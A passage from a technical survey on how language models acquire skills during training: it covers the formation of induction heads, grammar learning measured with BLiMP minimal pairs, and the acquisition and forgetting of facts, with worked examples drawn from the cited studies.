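Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model by hand. Its first layer has one weight for each distance back in the text, and its second layer has weights that determine which tokens match. The first update pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, but pushes the first layer mostly towards the current position, which doesn't help it count pairs. If the second layer has barely changed, the model in effect counts single tokens. The weight for one position back becomes the largest only with the second update.

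In this simplified model, the later layer starts to learn its part first. It can do so because the earlier layer begins by attending evenly to all the preceding tokens, so the vector at each position already contains a little information about the token before it. The evidence for this order was less clear in real Transformers. But as in the simplified model, their first layer also began to favour tokens at other odd-numbered distances, such as three back, while it was learning to look one token back.

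### Why the loss stays flat between solutions

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, give a mathematical reason for the plateaus. They studied a simplified two-layer Transformer on tasks like Edelman and colleagues' but with longer dependencies, which it solves by counting n-grams in the current sequence. They proved that solutions that count shorter n-grams are near-stationary points of the loss, where the gradient is almost zero.

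For example, suppose the token after b is a with probability 0.9 if the token before b was a, and 0.3 if it was another b. If the two cases are equally common, a model that counts pairs will predict a with probability 0.6 after every b. This is 0.3 too low in the first case and 0.3 too high in the second. The gradient on a weight is the average of the prediction error multiplied by the weight's effect on the log-probabilities. If that effect is the same in both cases, the errors cancel and the gradient is zero.

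To do better, the model has to distinguish the two cases, which requires a head that fetches the token two positions back and a later layer that uses it. Let u be the strength with which the head copies that token, and w the strength with which the later layer responds to it. The effect on the prediction is proportional to uw. The derivative of uw with respect to u is w, and its derivative with respect to w is u, so when both strengths are zero, neither gets a gradient. The model stays where it is until noise in the updates or the curvature of the loss moves it away. (Repeated pauses and jumps of this kind resemble saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training lingers near one partial solution before moving quickly to the next.)

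Varre and colleagues' proof applies in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. They also trained the simplified Transformer on sequences of 32 tokens in which each token depended on the previous two. Both heads in the first layer first attended evenly to all earlier tokens, then both attended to the token one position back, and finally one shifted to the token two positions back. The loss was nearly flat between these changes.

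The theorem explains the pauses better than the order. Under some additional assumptions, a solution that ignores the nearest token and uses only the one two positions back is also near-stationary, so something else must determine which partial solutions a model reaches. The theorem also doesn't predict how long a model will stay at each one.

### Corpus pairs first, then the induction circuit

Edelman and colleagues' sequences had no stable corpus statistics to learn, but natural text has both pairs that are stable across the corpus and pairs that hold only within one document. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) combined the two in artificial sequences of characters. Most characters followed the pair statistics of Shakespeare's text, but a few trigger characters each had a single successor throughout a sequence, chosen at random for each sequence.

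When a trigger appeared again, a two-layer Transformer predicted the next character with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were always the same characters, and 95% if they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

Bietti and colleagues froze many of the weights in a simplified two-layer model to follow its learning in detail. The model learned the Shakespeare pairs quickly and the induction circuit more slowly. A Shakespeare pair needs only a path from the current token to the prediction, while a pair from the context needs two attention heads that work together.

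The model learned the circuit from the output backwards. It first learned to turn attended tokens into predictions, while its attention was still evenly spread, and the heads then learned where to attend. Evenly spread attention is already a little informative, because the token that follows a frequent trigger will be unusually common in that sequence. This order agrees with Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, in which the later layer also got a useful signal first. The parts of an induction circuit depend on one another, but the rest can begin to form before the previous-token head is complete.

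Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied these dependencies by clamping, or fixing, selected activations throughout training. They identified three underlying sub-circuits and attributed the sudden change to the interaction between them.

A simplified calculation shows how gradual growth in three parts can produce a jump. Suppose the benefit to the model is the product of three strengths, each of which starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two.

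| Time | Each strength | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.000 |

The product barely changes for more than half of this period, although every part is growing. Clamping one strength at 1 from the start lets the other two reach 1 after only 2.3 units of time. Clamping can therefore reveal which part is slowing the others, and measuring the parts separately might give some warning of the jump.

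### What changes the timing

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a modified Transformer on a minimal copying task. It found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context would make the head take about four times as long to form. Muşat and colleagues also proved that training in this setting stays within 19 dimensions of weight space, and found that only three of these account for the head's emergence.

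The square law probably doesn't carry over directly to natural text, where a name often recurs within a few sentences, however long the context is. Olsson and colleagues' models had contexts of 8,192 tokens, four times as long as Pythia's, so the law would predict that they took 16 times as long to form induction heads. The signs of in-context learning in Pythia don't suggest a difference nearly that large, although the two sets of models differ in other ways too.

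Copying must also improve predictions on the training data. An induction head does not help on a text in which no token recurs, and it helps little if the same pairs of tokens recur in every text, because the model can then store them in its weights. The most favourable data are bursty, meaning that a word such as "Dursley" occurs many times in a few documents and hardly at all in the rest. Bietti and colleagues' triggers are an extreme case, because the token that follows each trigger is constant within a sequence but unpredictable between sequences.

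When Bietti and colleagues used the same trigger characters in every sequence, the trained induction head responded only to those characters, but when the triggers varied, it responded to any repeated character. A model trained on a narrow set of repetitions could therefore pass a copying test on familiar tokens without having a general copying mechanism.

Singh and colleagues report that the sub-circuits they identified help explain why the timing of induction head formation depends on the data. But the dependence may be weak across ordinary collections of text. When Olsson and colleagues trained small models only on books instead of their usual mixture of web pages, books and code, the transition developed in the same way.

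Differences in batch size make it harder to compare when circuits form. If a circuit needs a fixed number of updates, doubling the batch size doubles the number of tokens processed before it forms. If it needs a fixed number of examples, the token count stays the same and the number of steps halves. Olsson and colleagues' models all used about a million tokens per step in early training, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

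### Later forms of copying

In-context recall doesn't appear all at once. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on sequences that switched between several time series, each with its own rule. A label before each segment identified the series about to resume. To predict the first value after a label, the model had to recall which series the label stood for. To predict the next value, it could recognise the series from the value it had just received.

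The models learned to continue a resumed series well before they learned to restart one from its label. When Daniels and colleagues pruned away unnecessary connections, they found separate circuits for the two predictions. OLMo checkpoints showed a similar gap on a translation task, where models learned to predict the second token of an answer before they learned to predict the first. When a model appears to acquire in-context learning therefore depends on which token the test scores.

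Induction heads still matter in fully trained models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on artificial sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but became much worse, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

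This is evidence against the idea that other circuits completely replace induction heads, at least for artificial sequences. However, the heads in a finished model may not be the ones that formed early. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual heads across checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues did this for small attention-only models, in which induction heads accounted for nearly all in-context learning from the beginning of the transition to the end of training. In larger models, some copying features form much later. Most of those that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B appeared only after the model had processed at least 20 billion tokens.

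## When grammar is acquired

A model needs grammar to choose "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but not to copy a word from the context. Researchers test for grammatical knowledge with minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical.

### Minimal pairs

Most studies of grammar during training use a benchmark that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) introduced in *BLiMP*. It covers 67 contrasts in English grammar, called paradigms, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum

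log P(sentence) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where wᵢ is the i-th token. A model that guesses passes half of the pairs.

One easy minimal pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Suppose a model gives "disgust" a probability of 0.0006 after "These casseroles" and "disgusts" a probability of 0.0002, and gives the rest of the sentence the same probability in both cases. The model passes, although both verbs have very low probabilities. Minimal pairs can therefore detect a preference long before a model would write such a sentence.

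A harder pair is "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" Both sentences contain the same words, so a model can't choose between them by word frequency. English speakers can't move "which" to the front of a question and leave "bikes" behind. Linguists call a part of a sentence that blocks such movement an island. The largest GPT-2 model in the main comparison scored 89% on subject-verb agreement and 71% on islands, while individual people scored 91% and 85%. Two networks trained on about 100 million tokens or fewer scored slightly below 50% on islands.

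The two sentences in a pair need to be the same length, because every additional token lowers a sentence's probability. Warstadt and colleagues ensured this by generating the pairs from templates, which occasionally produced odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the benchmark for such implausible meanings and its limited variety of structures.

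A model can also get a pair right for the wrong reason. It might assign a higher probability to "The cats are numerous" than to "The cats is numerous" only because "numerous" is more likely after "are". Warstadt and colleagues found that comparing only the probability of the critical word gave similar results overall, though not for every paradigm.

### The same order in different models

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues used BLiMP to compare small models during training. They trained four 4-layer versions of GPT-2 with different seeds, one 12-layer version, and two sizes of Transformer-XL, a Transformer designed for longer contexts. These models trained on about 3 billion words from Wikipedia and books. Three more 4-layer models trained on web pages, film subtitles or news.

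At each checkpoint, Choshen and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on all 67 paradigms and correlated these accuracies between models. The correlation between the four seeds was zero before training, very high by step 10,000, and stayed high. Because larger models learn at a different pace, the researchers compared the 4-layer and 12-layer models at equal perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) and found a correlation above 0.9. The models also mostly passed and failed the same individual pairs, with a kappa of 0.83. Changing the training text affected the accuracies more than changing the seed did, but the difference shrank with training.

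Choshen and colleagues conclude that a model's average accuracy is enough to predict which paradigms it has learned. They found that the 4-layer model most resembled each checkpoint of the 12-layer model when their average accuracies were closest. However, 5-gram models could have the same average accuracy as a neural network but succeed on different paradigms.

The 4-layer models averaged only 67%, so this is mostly evidence about early learning. High correlations between accuracies also don't guarantee a shared order of acquisition, because some paradigms might be easier for every model from the start.

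### Passing a grammar test with word frequencies

Choshen and colleagues' control shows how easily this can happen. A unigram model, which ignores context, scored 100% on seven BLiMP paradigms, 98.1% on another, and 0% on eight.

These extreme scores arise when every pair in a paradigm makes the same swap. In the pair "Tom thinks that he won" and "Tom thinks that himself won", "he" is much more common than "himself", so a unigram model passes this pair and every other pair like it. If the rarer word were always correct, the same model would fail them all. The model has no grammar in either case, so its scores reflect only which words the test sentences use.

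From the beginning, the 4-layer model did well on six of the eight paradigms that the unigram model solved. The unigram model failed completely on eight others, and on three of those the 4-layer model also started at 0% and improved later. One would expect these scores while a model's predictions mostly reflect word frequencies. A model may therefore succeed early without using grammar, and a rise from 0% to 50% may only mean that it has stopped favouring common words.

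The unigram control also weakens the evidence for a shared order early in training, because two models that had learned only the same word frequencies would have identical accuracies on all 67 paradigms. Word frequencies are less likely to explain the later agreement, since the resemblance to the unigram model dropped quickly while the correlation between seeds stayed high. The 4-layer model also did well from the start on four of the paradigms where the unigram model scored 0%, so it was already using some context.

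To find out what kind of context the model used, Choshen and colleagues trained two altered 4-layer models that ignored word order. One averaged over all the preceding words and the other over only the last five. At first, the normal model's accuracies were closer to those of the altered models than to those of n-gram models, which do use word order. Later they were closer to those of the n-gram models, particularly the bigram model, but this resemblance peaked early in training and then declined. This suggests that the model first used the identity of nearby words, then their order, and then more distant or structural information. The last step is the least certain, because the model could have become less like the n-gram models without using that kind of information.

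Accuracy can also fall as a model improves. Choshen and colleagues found paradigms on which performance started well and then got worse. A model could solve some of these by preferring one word or phrase. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) reports U-shaped curves for many phenomena across 705 checkpoints from 15 models. On most phenomena, accuracy barely improved over the first 100 million tokens and then rose sharply. When a curve is U-shaped, the point at which a model counts as having acquired a phenomenon depends on whether it must pass a threshold once or stay above it.

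### Comparisons with children

Children also acquire grammatical structures in a fairly regular order. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) compared 48 GPT-2 models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months. The models had 12 layers and differed only in random seed. The researchers trained them on 181 megabytes of English Wikipedia text and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of minimal pairs from BLiMP and two other benchmarks.

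All the models ended above chance on 64 of the 96 sets. For these, Evanson and colleagues defined acquisition time as the number of steps a model needed to reach 90% of its own final accuracy. The order of acquisition had an average correlation of 0.743 between pairs of models. The models improved on most sets in parallel, and accuracy was already rising on 95% of sets in the first 300 steps. Choshen and colleagues' control illustrates why some of this early improvement could come from word frequencies.

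Only three of the tests matched structures that the children's study recorded. Children produced simple subject-verb sentences first, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses. In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy on subject-verb agreement passed 55% for these structures in the same order.

Evanson and colleagues calculate that 46 matches would be almost impossible if each model learned in a random order. But the models shared an architecture, a training text and a set of test sentences, so they were likely to learn in the same order as each other, whether or not it matched the children's. Three items have six possible orders, so if all the models had converged on one order unrelated to the children's, it would still have had a one in six chance of matching. The 48 seeds are therefore good evidence that the models agree with each other, but much weaker evidence that they resemble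 children.

The models may also have learned only to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. That rule gives the right answer in "The cat of the lady is hungry", where both nouns are singular, but the wrong one in "The cat of the ladies is hungry". A model that scored 90% on the first kind of sentence and 40% on the second would score 65% on an equal mixture, well above the 55% threshold. Evanson and colleagues found that their models never rose above chance on the misleading sentences with relative clauses, and barely reached chance on the misleading sentences in the second stage. A GPT-2 model trained on far more text scored above 75% on such sentences.

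The choice of criterion also affected the order. When Evanson and colleagues ranked all 64 sets by the 90% rule, agreement in simple sentences was among the last, while one type of long-distance question was among the first. They suggest that when a test's final accuracy is low, noise can push accuracy past 90% of that final value very early.

Models may also differ from children, who know many words before they master complex sentences. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compares models that read pieces of words with models that read single characters. Over training, the subword models' accuracy on word tests was highly correlated with their accuracy on more than half of the BLiMP phenomena. The correlation was much weaker in the character models, so the relation between learning words and grammar depends partly on how the text is split.

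### Grammar before facts

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared when a model learns grammar with when it learns other skills. They retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, on 205 gigabytes of text. They saved about 62 checkpoints over a million updates and recorded when each group of tests reached 97% of its best score.

Linear classifiers reached this level at extracting parts of speech and other grammatical information from the internal states within the first 20% of the run, or about 25 billion tokens. BLiMP took 36% of the run, and most tests of facts and common sense took more than half. The model made little progress on many of the reasoning tests. The general pattern was the same in models trained only on Wikipedia, only on news or only on stories, and in models trained on 4, 12 or 36 gigabytes of text.

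The tests also differ in format. BLiMP only requires the model to give the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, while the factual tests require the correct word to have the highest probability in the whole vocabulary. If the probability of a correct birthplace rises from 0.001 to 0.1 while a wrong one stays at 0.2, the factual score doesn't change, even though the model has learned a lot. The format could therefore explain part of the delay in factual scores. It is still plausible that models learn grammar before facts, because agreement matters in most sentences while a given birthplace appears in few documents.

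More recent checkpoints show a similar early plateau for grammar. According to *CxMP* (2026), the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models reached about 80% on BLiMP by around 50 billion tokens, roughly 1% of their training, and then gained only one or two points. Their ability to interpret the meaning of grammatical constructions kept improving for much longer.

### Word forms and embeddings in Pythia and OLMo

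In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues compared how language models learn word forms with how their word representations change. They studied six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters at 27 checkpoints each, along with five seeds of a small GPT-2 model and the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

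Their grammar test had 32 handmade contrasts: 12 for verbs, 11 for nouns and 9 for pronouns. For example, they compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop makes "book" ungrammatical, since "I love book" could otherwise continue as "I love book clubs".

To track semantics, they measured the cosine similarity between a word's embedding at a checkpoint and the same word's embedding at the end of training:

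cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|).

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Model | Word forms start to improve | Word forms level off | Embeddings level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | before about 100M tokens | 1B to 10B tokens | after 100B tokens |
| Olmo 3 | no checkpoints early enough | 10B to 100B tokens | about 2T tokens |

Both model families levelled off at giving the correct form about 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one. Pythia's embeddings began to approach their final directions only well after 1 billion tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn morphology (the forms words take) before semantics.

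But the embedding measure is a poor guide to when a model learns what words mean. A word's embedding can keep changing after the model has learned its meaning, because the layers that use the embedding can change with it. The embeddings levelled off about a third of the way through both runs, although Olmo 3 trained on roughly 20 times as many tokens. This suggests that when embeddings level off may depend more on the length of the run, perhaps through the learning rate, than on how much text a model needs to learn meanings.

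The early date for word forms is also uncertain, because the first improvements may not reflect any grammatical rule. Pythia reaches 100 million tokens at about step 48, when its predictions reflect little beyond word frequencies, and Shirin Abkenar and colleagues didn't control for frequency.

Performance on two tests of word associations improved even later. In one, the models had to pick three very different words from a list of ten. At the end of training, they gave the ten most varied of the 120 possible triples about as much probability as if all triples were equally likely. In the other, the models had to find a word that links three others, such as "chair" for "rocking", "wheel" and "high". They often preferred a word that resembled one in the prompt, such as "rock".

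The models differed on individual contrasts. After "Smiles indicate", the two smallest Pythia models wrongly preferred "happy" to "happiness". The 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models got it right, the 6.9-billion-parameter model got it wrong, and the 12-billion-parameter model got it right again. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models learn a stronger association between "smiles" and "happy", but they tested one sentence and one run per size, so the pattern could be due to chance. Results also varied by seed, as three of the five GPT-2 models failed a verb test, though all five passed this noun test. The Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo 2 models all preferred "This book is my" to "This book is mine", which the researchers attribute to the frequency of "is my".

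### Length, depth, distance or frequency

These studies controlled sentence length better than any other factor. BLiMP matches it within each pair, and Choshen and colleagues also checked whether paradigms with longer sentences were harder for the model. They did the same for syntactic depth, the longest path from a word to the root of the sentence's parse tree. Neither predicted accuracy well, although depth was the worse predictor early in training and the better one later. Both are properties of whole sentences, and a long or deeply nested sentence can contain an easy contrast.

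None of the studies isolated the effect of **dependency distance**, the number of words between two words that depend on each other, on acquisition time. In finished models, Warstadt and colleagues found that inserting an adjective between "that" and "man" lowered neural networks' accuracy by 3 to 5 points, compared with 35 for a 5-gram model. A misleading noun had a much larger effect, with GPT-2 scoring 22 points lower on sentences like "The sisters of Cheryl bake" than on sentences without the extra noun. A competing noun seems to be a bigger obstacle for these networks than distance alone. Evanson and colleagues' comparison also supports this, because the misleading and helpful sentences had the same structure.

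Choshen, Evanson, Liu, Shirin Abkenar and their colleagues did not control for how often a construction appears in the training data. Evanson and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of frequency from that of complexity. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested the effect of frequency by changing the training data. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models for 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text, and chose the nine BLiMP paradigms on which the model scored worst. For each paradigm, they replaced 1% of the text with synthetic documents containing about 3,000 examples of the construction. A control model received unrelated synthetic text instead.

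| Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence | Ordinary text | Unrelated synthetic text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests Ann invited ever sang. | The guests only Ann invited ever sang. | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| It's herself that Mary blamed. | It's herself that blamed Mary. | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Ann would buy which car? | Which would Ann buy car? | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
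| The aunts who visited Mary hurt themselves. | The aunts who visited Mary hurt herself. | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

(The sentences illustrate the paradigms and are not from the benchmark.)

Eight of the nine paradigms improved, though two of those stayed below 50%. On the second construction in the table, about 30 examples raised accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%. Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored only 49.6% on it. More ordinary text is therefore not a reliable substitute for examples of the relevant construction. However, the synthetic examples followed the same syntactic templates as the test, so some of the gain may come from learning those templates rather than a general grammatical rule.

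The exception was the contrast between "themselves" and "herself", where 3,000 examples did not help. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that this contrast is difficult because the subject is distant and a competing noun is nearby, which fits the results on misleading nouns. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) reports similar persistent difficulties in Romanian with binding, which covers words like "herself", and with extraction, which covers questions like the one about John's bikes.

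Renduchintala and Bhatia's main experiment measured accuracy at the end of training, so it is evidence about whether a model learns a construction, not when. Researchers could test the order directly by adding different amounts of each construction to the training data, training models with several seeds for each amount, and using saved checkpoints to compare when the models learn each construction.

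## When facts are acquired

The term "factual knowledge" is used for three abilities that a model can acquire at different times. A model may complete a sentence from its training data, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", but fail when the wording changes to "Curie's native city is". Or it may complete both but be unable to use the fact in an inference, such as naming the river that runs through her birthplace.

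Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, trained a model on passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They then tested whether it could complete a sentence from a passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a new sentence that required combining several facts from the passage. After the model trained on a passage, the probability of the right ending rose most for the exact sentence, less for the paraphrase and least for the inference. When the model saw differently worded versions of a passage instead of identical copies, the gap between exact sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared.

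### Learning invented biographies

Real facts are hard to study because researchers can't easily control how often they appear in training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) instead trained small Transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people, usually 64,000 of them. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The researchers drew the attributes at random, so a model could not infer one from another.

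Each biography had six sentences in random order, such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." Each attribute had 25 sentence templates, and the researchers held back five of them for each person to use in testing. The test therefore measures whether a model can recall a fact in wording it hasn't seen used for that person.

The name and the type of attribute always came before the attribute, so the loss on Zhu's major, "Statistics", measures what the model has stored about Zhu. A model that has learned only that there are 100 equally common majors has a loss of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, on each major. A lower loss requires information about individuals.

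Learning had three phases. Very early, the models learned the overall distribution of each attribute, and their loss fell to the level of a model with no information about individuals. The loss then stayed flat, and accuracy remained near zero. Finally, the models began to link names to attributes, and the loss fell again. At about the same time, they began to give confident wrong answers about people not in the training data.

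The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each person appears, so the models left the plateau after roughly the same number of biographies per person. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without standard attention.

### The circuit that forms during the plateau

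Earlier work on how trained Transformers recall facts describes three steps. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token. Feed-forward layers then use the name as a key to look up stored information. A later attention layer then moves the relevant attribute to the position where the model must predict it. During training, until this later attention forms, the error on "Statistics" produces weight updates that mostly concern irrelevant words, and the feed-forward layers learn little about Zhu.

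To test whether attention was delaying learning, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved copies at different steps. They then trained a second model from the same initial weights, but made it use the attention patterns of one of the saved copies. When that copy had been saved after the plateau, the second model had no plateau.

Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. By then, the reference model was attending mostly to words like "degree", which identify the type of attribute, and less to the name. This helps a model predict the overall distribution of majors but slows its learning about individuals. A simple early solution seems to delay a better one here, as it does with single-token counting and induction heads.

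Zucchet and colleagues also consider a statistical explanation for the plateau, in which a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. The link between plateau length and population size fits this explanation. But the second model showed no plateau when trained on the same data, so the need for repeated examples can't be the whole cause.

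### Common people, rare people and a data schedule

In further experiments, the probability of choosing the i-th person for a biography was proportional to i^(−α). With α = 0, everyone appears equally often, and with α = 1, the hundredth person appears a hundredth as often as the first. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. A small group of frequently appearing people seems to be enough for the recall circuit to form, and the model can then use that circuit for everyone else.

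After the plateau, an uneven distribution becomes a disadvantage, because the rarest people take the longest to learn. The α that gave the lowest final loss was therefore higher for large populations and short runs, where the plateau would otherwise take up much of the training.

Changing the distribution during training avoids this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues trained models on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally. The early biographies were no easier than the later ones, whereas most curricula start with easier data. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached 94.92% accuracy. A control model trained on only 83,000 people throughout reached 97.72% on those people, equivalent to 63.26% of the full population, so the benefit did not come simply from having fewer people to learn. The result comes from one artificial task, with a single seed for each setting.

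### Gains and losses in a real pretraining run

Before the biography experiments, Chang and colleagues studied facts in a real pretraining run. They resumed training from checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the original data with 120 invented passages added. Of these passages, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times verbatim, and 40 appeared ten times in different wordings, with 100 steps between appearances.

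The log-probability of the right answers jumped after each exposure, then fell until the next one. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and both ended at a similar level. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. However, checkpoints trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than those trained on 170 billion. This would make sense if the recall circuit had already formed by 170 billion tokens, but Chang and colleagues did not look for such a circuit.

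Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. Setting the share of the gain that remains after one step to 1, the share that remains after t steps is approximately

R(t) = 1 − a log₁₀ t,

where a was between 0.14 and 0.26 for the 7-billion-parameter model. (Chang and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithms, but only base 10 fits their batch size and results.)

Suppose that a is 0.25, that each exposure adds 1 nat to the log-probability of an answer, and that forgetting restarts from the new total after each exposure. If a fact appears every 10 steps, the first gain of 1 nat shrinks to 0.75 before the second exposure raises it to 1.75, which then shrinks to 1.31 before the third. The gain left just before each exposure approaches R/(1 − R), or 3 nats, where R is the fraction retained between exposures, here 0.75.

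| Steps between exposures | Share of gain retained | Gain left before the next exposure, in the long run | Probability of an answer that started at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 3.00 nats | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50% | 1.00 nats | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.33 nats | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0 nats | 0.010 |

In this example, a model that sees a fact once every 10,000 steps completely forgets it before each new exposure, even after a hundred exposures. The example leaves out related facts, which could help the model remember, but it shows how longer training might not be enough to learn a rare fact.

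Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between appearances of a fact at which the model's knowledge of it can still accumulate. Their estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model range from about 70 billion to over 1 trillion tokens. These are large extrapolations, because the researchers tracked forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens. A small change in the forgetting curve after that point could change the threshold a lot. When they reduced the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter.

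Information about a fact may also remain in the weights after the fact's probability falls. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models that lost their recall of old facts during fine-tuning (further training) on new ones. Recall then partly returned, although the old facts never reappeared in the data, so some of the information must have survived while the models could not retrieve it.

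### Document counts and accuracy

If facts accumulate through repeated exposure, models should answer questions about common facts more accurately. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tested this by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the number of such documents in models with up to 176 billion parameters, and the paper reports both correlational and causal evidence for the relationship. It estimates that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few such documents.

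Counting relevant documents is difficult because a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses documents that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team". A search for "Buffalo" also finds documents about the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) used software to identify the people, places and organisations mentioned in English Wikipedia, and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the text. These models answered 7.4% of a set of factual questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Pythia-1.4B, which trained on far more text, scored 8.7% and 67%.

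Models also learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly, so two facts that appear in the same number of documents may not be equally easy to learn. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learned more of the frequent facts than the rarer ones, but also forgot more of them over training. This may be partly because a model can only forget a fact it has already learned.

A model can also answer correctly from frequency alone, without knowing the fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that larger countries tend to be mentioned more often in OLMo-2-13B's training data, with a correlation of 0.62 between log area and log mentions. A model could therefore often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the name that appears more often, much as a unigram model can pass some grammar tests.

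### The same fact in different formats

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through checkpoints of two Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice, and true-or-false statements. If a model stored each fact only once, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it could handle. This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of facts and formats that could test it in the 7-billion-parameter model, and for 50.3% of such pairs in the larger model.

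Some of these failures may only mean that certain formats need a stronger memory of the fact. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as able to handle a format once it could retrieve only a quarter of the facts in it. Facts that a model could only recognise, as in multiple choice, rarely carried over to formats in which it had to produce the answer. There is stronger evidence from finished models that facts are stored separately for different formats. In OLMo-2-7B, Elhelo and colleagues switched off small sets of neurons and attention heads that they had linked to one fact in one format. On a test about countries' official languages, performance in that format fell by 29% to 89%, while performance on other formats and other facts changed by at most 8%.

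In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on invented facts. Here too, all eight learned to confirm a correct answer before they could give it themselves. Olmo 3 learned to handle true-or-false statements late in training, but these eight models were already finished before the fine-tuning began and had probably learned how to answer such questions.

Even within one format, the measured acquisition time depends on the scoring rule. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed OLMo-7B from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens. For facts whose answer is a name, the model placed the correct name among its ten most likely answers fairly early and learned to rank it first later. The same fact would therefore count as acquired earlier under a top-ten criterion than under a top-one criterion.

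### Why frequency matters more than it does for grammar

Grammatical contrasts differ in both structure and frequency, so it is difficult to tell which delays a rare construction. Facts such as birthplaces can differ in frequency while having the same form. In one of the biography experiments, 8,000 of the 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the model had trained on about 89 biographies of each person in this group and 11 of each of the others. It recalled the attributes of the more frequent group correctly, but its accuracy on the rest was only around 50%. Both groups had the same kinds of attributes in the same sentence templates, so the difference must come from frequency.

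Frequency also matters for grammar, but in Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiment extra examples did not help with every construction. Frequency seems to explain more of the variation between facts than between grammatical constructions.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) provides similar evidence from facts in 12 languages, which it followed through OLMo-7B checkpoints. According to Elhelo and colleagues' summary, how often a fact appeared largely predicted whether the model could recall it, and transfer from other languages played a smaller part. But frequency may not affect every kind of fact in the same way, since the patterns of learning and forgetting in Gottesman and colleagues' models differed between types of relation.

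## The order of whole tasks, and how the definition of "acquired" changes it

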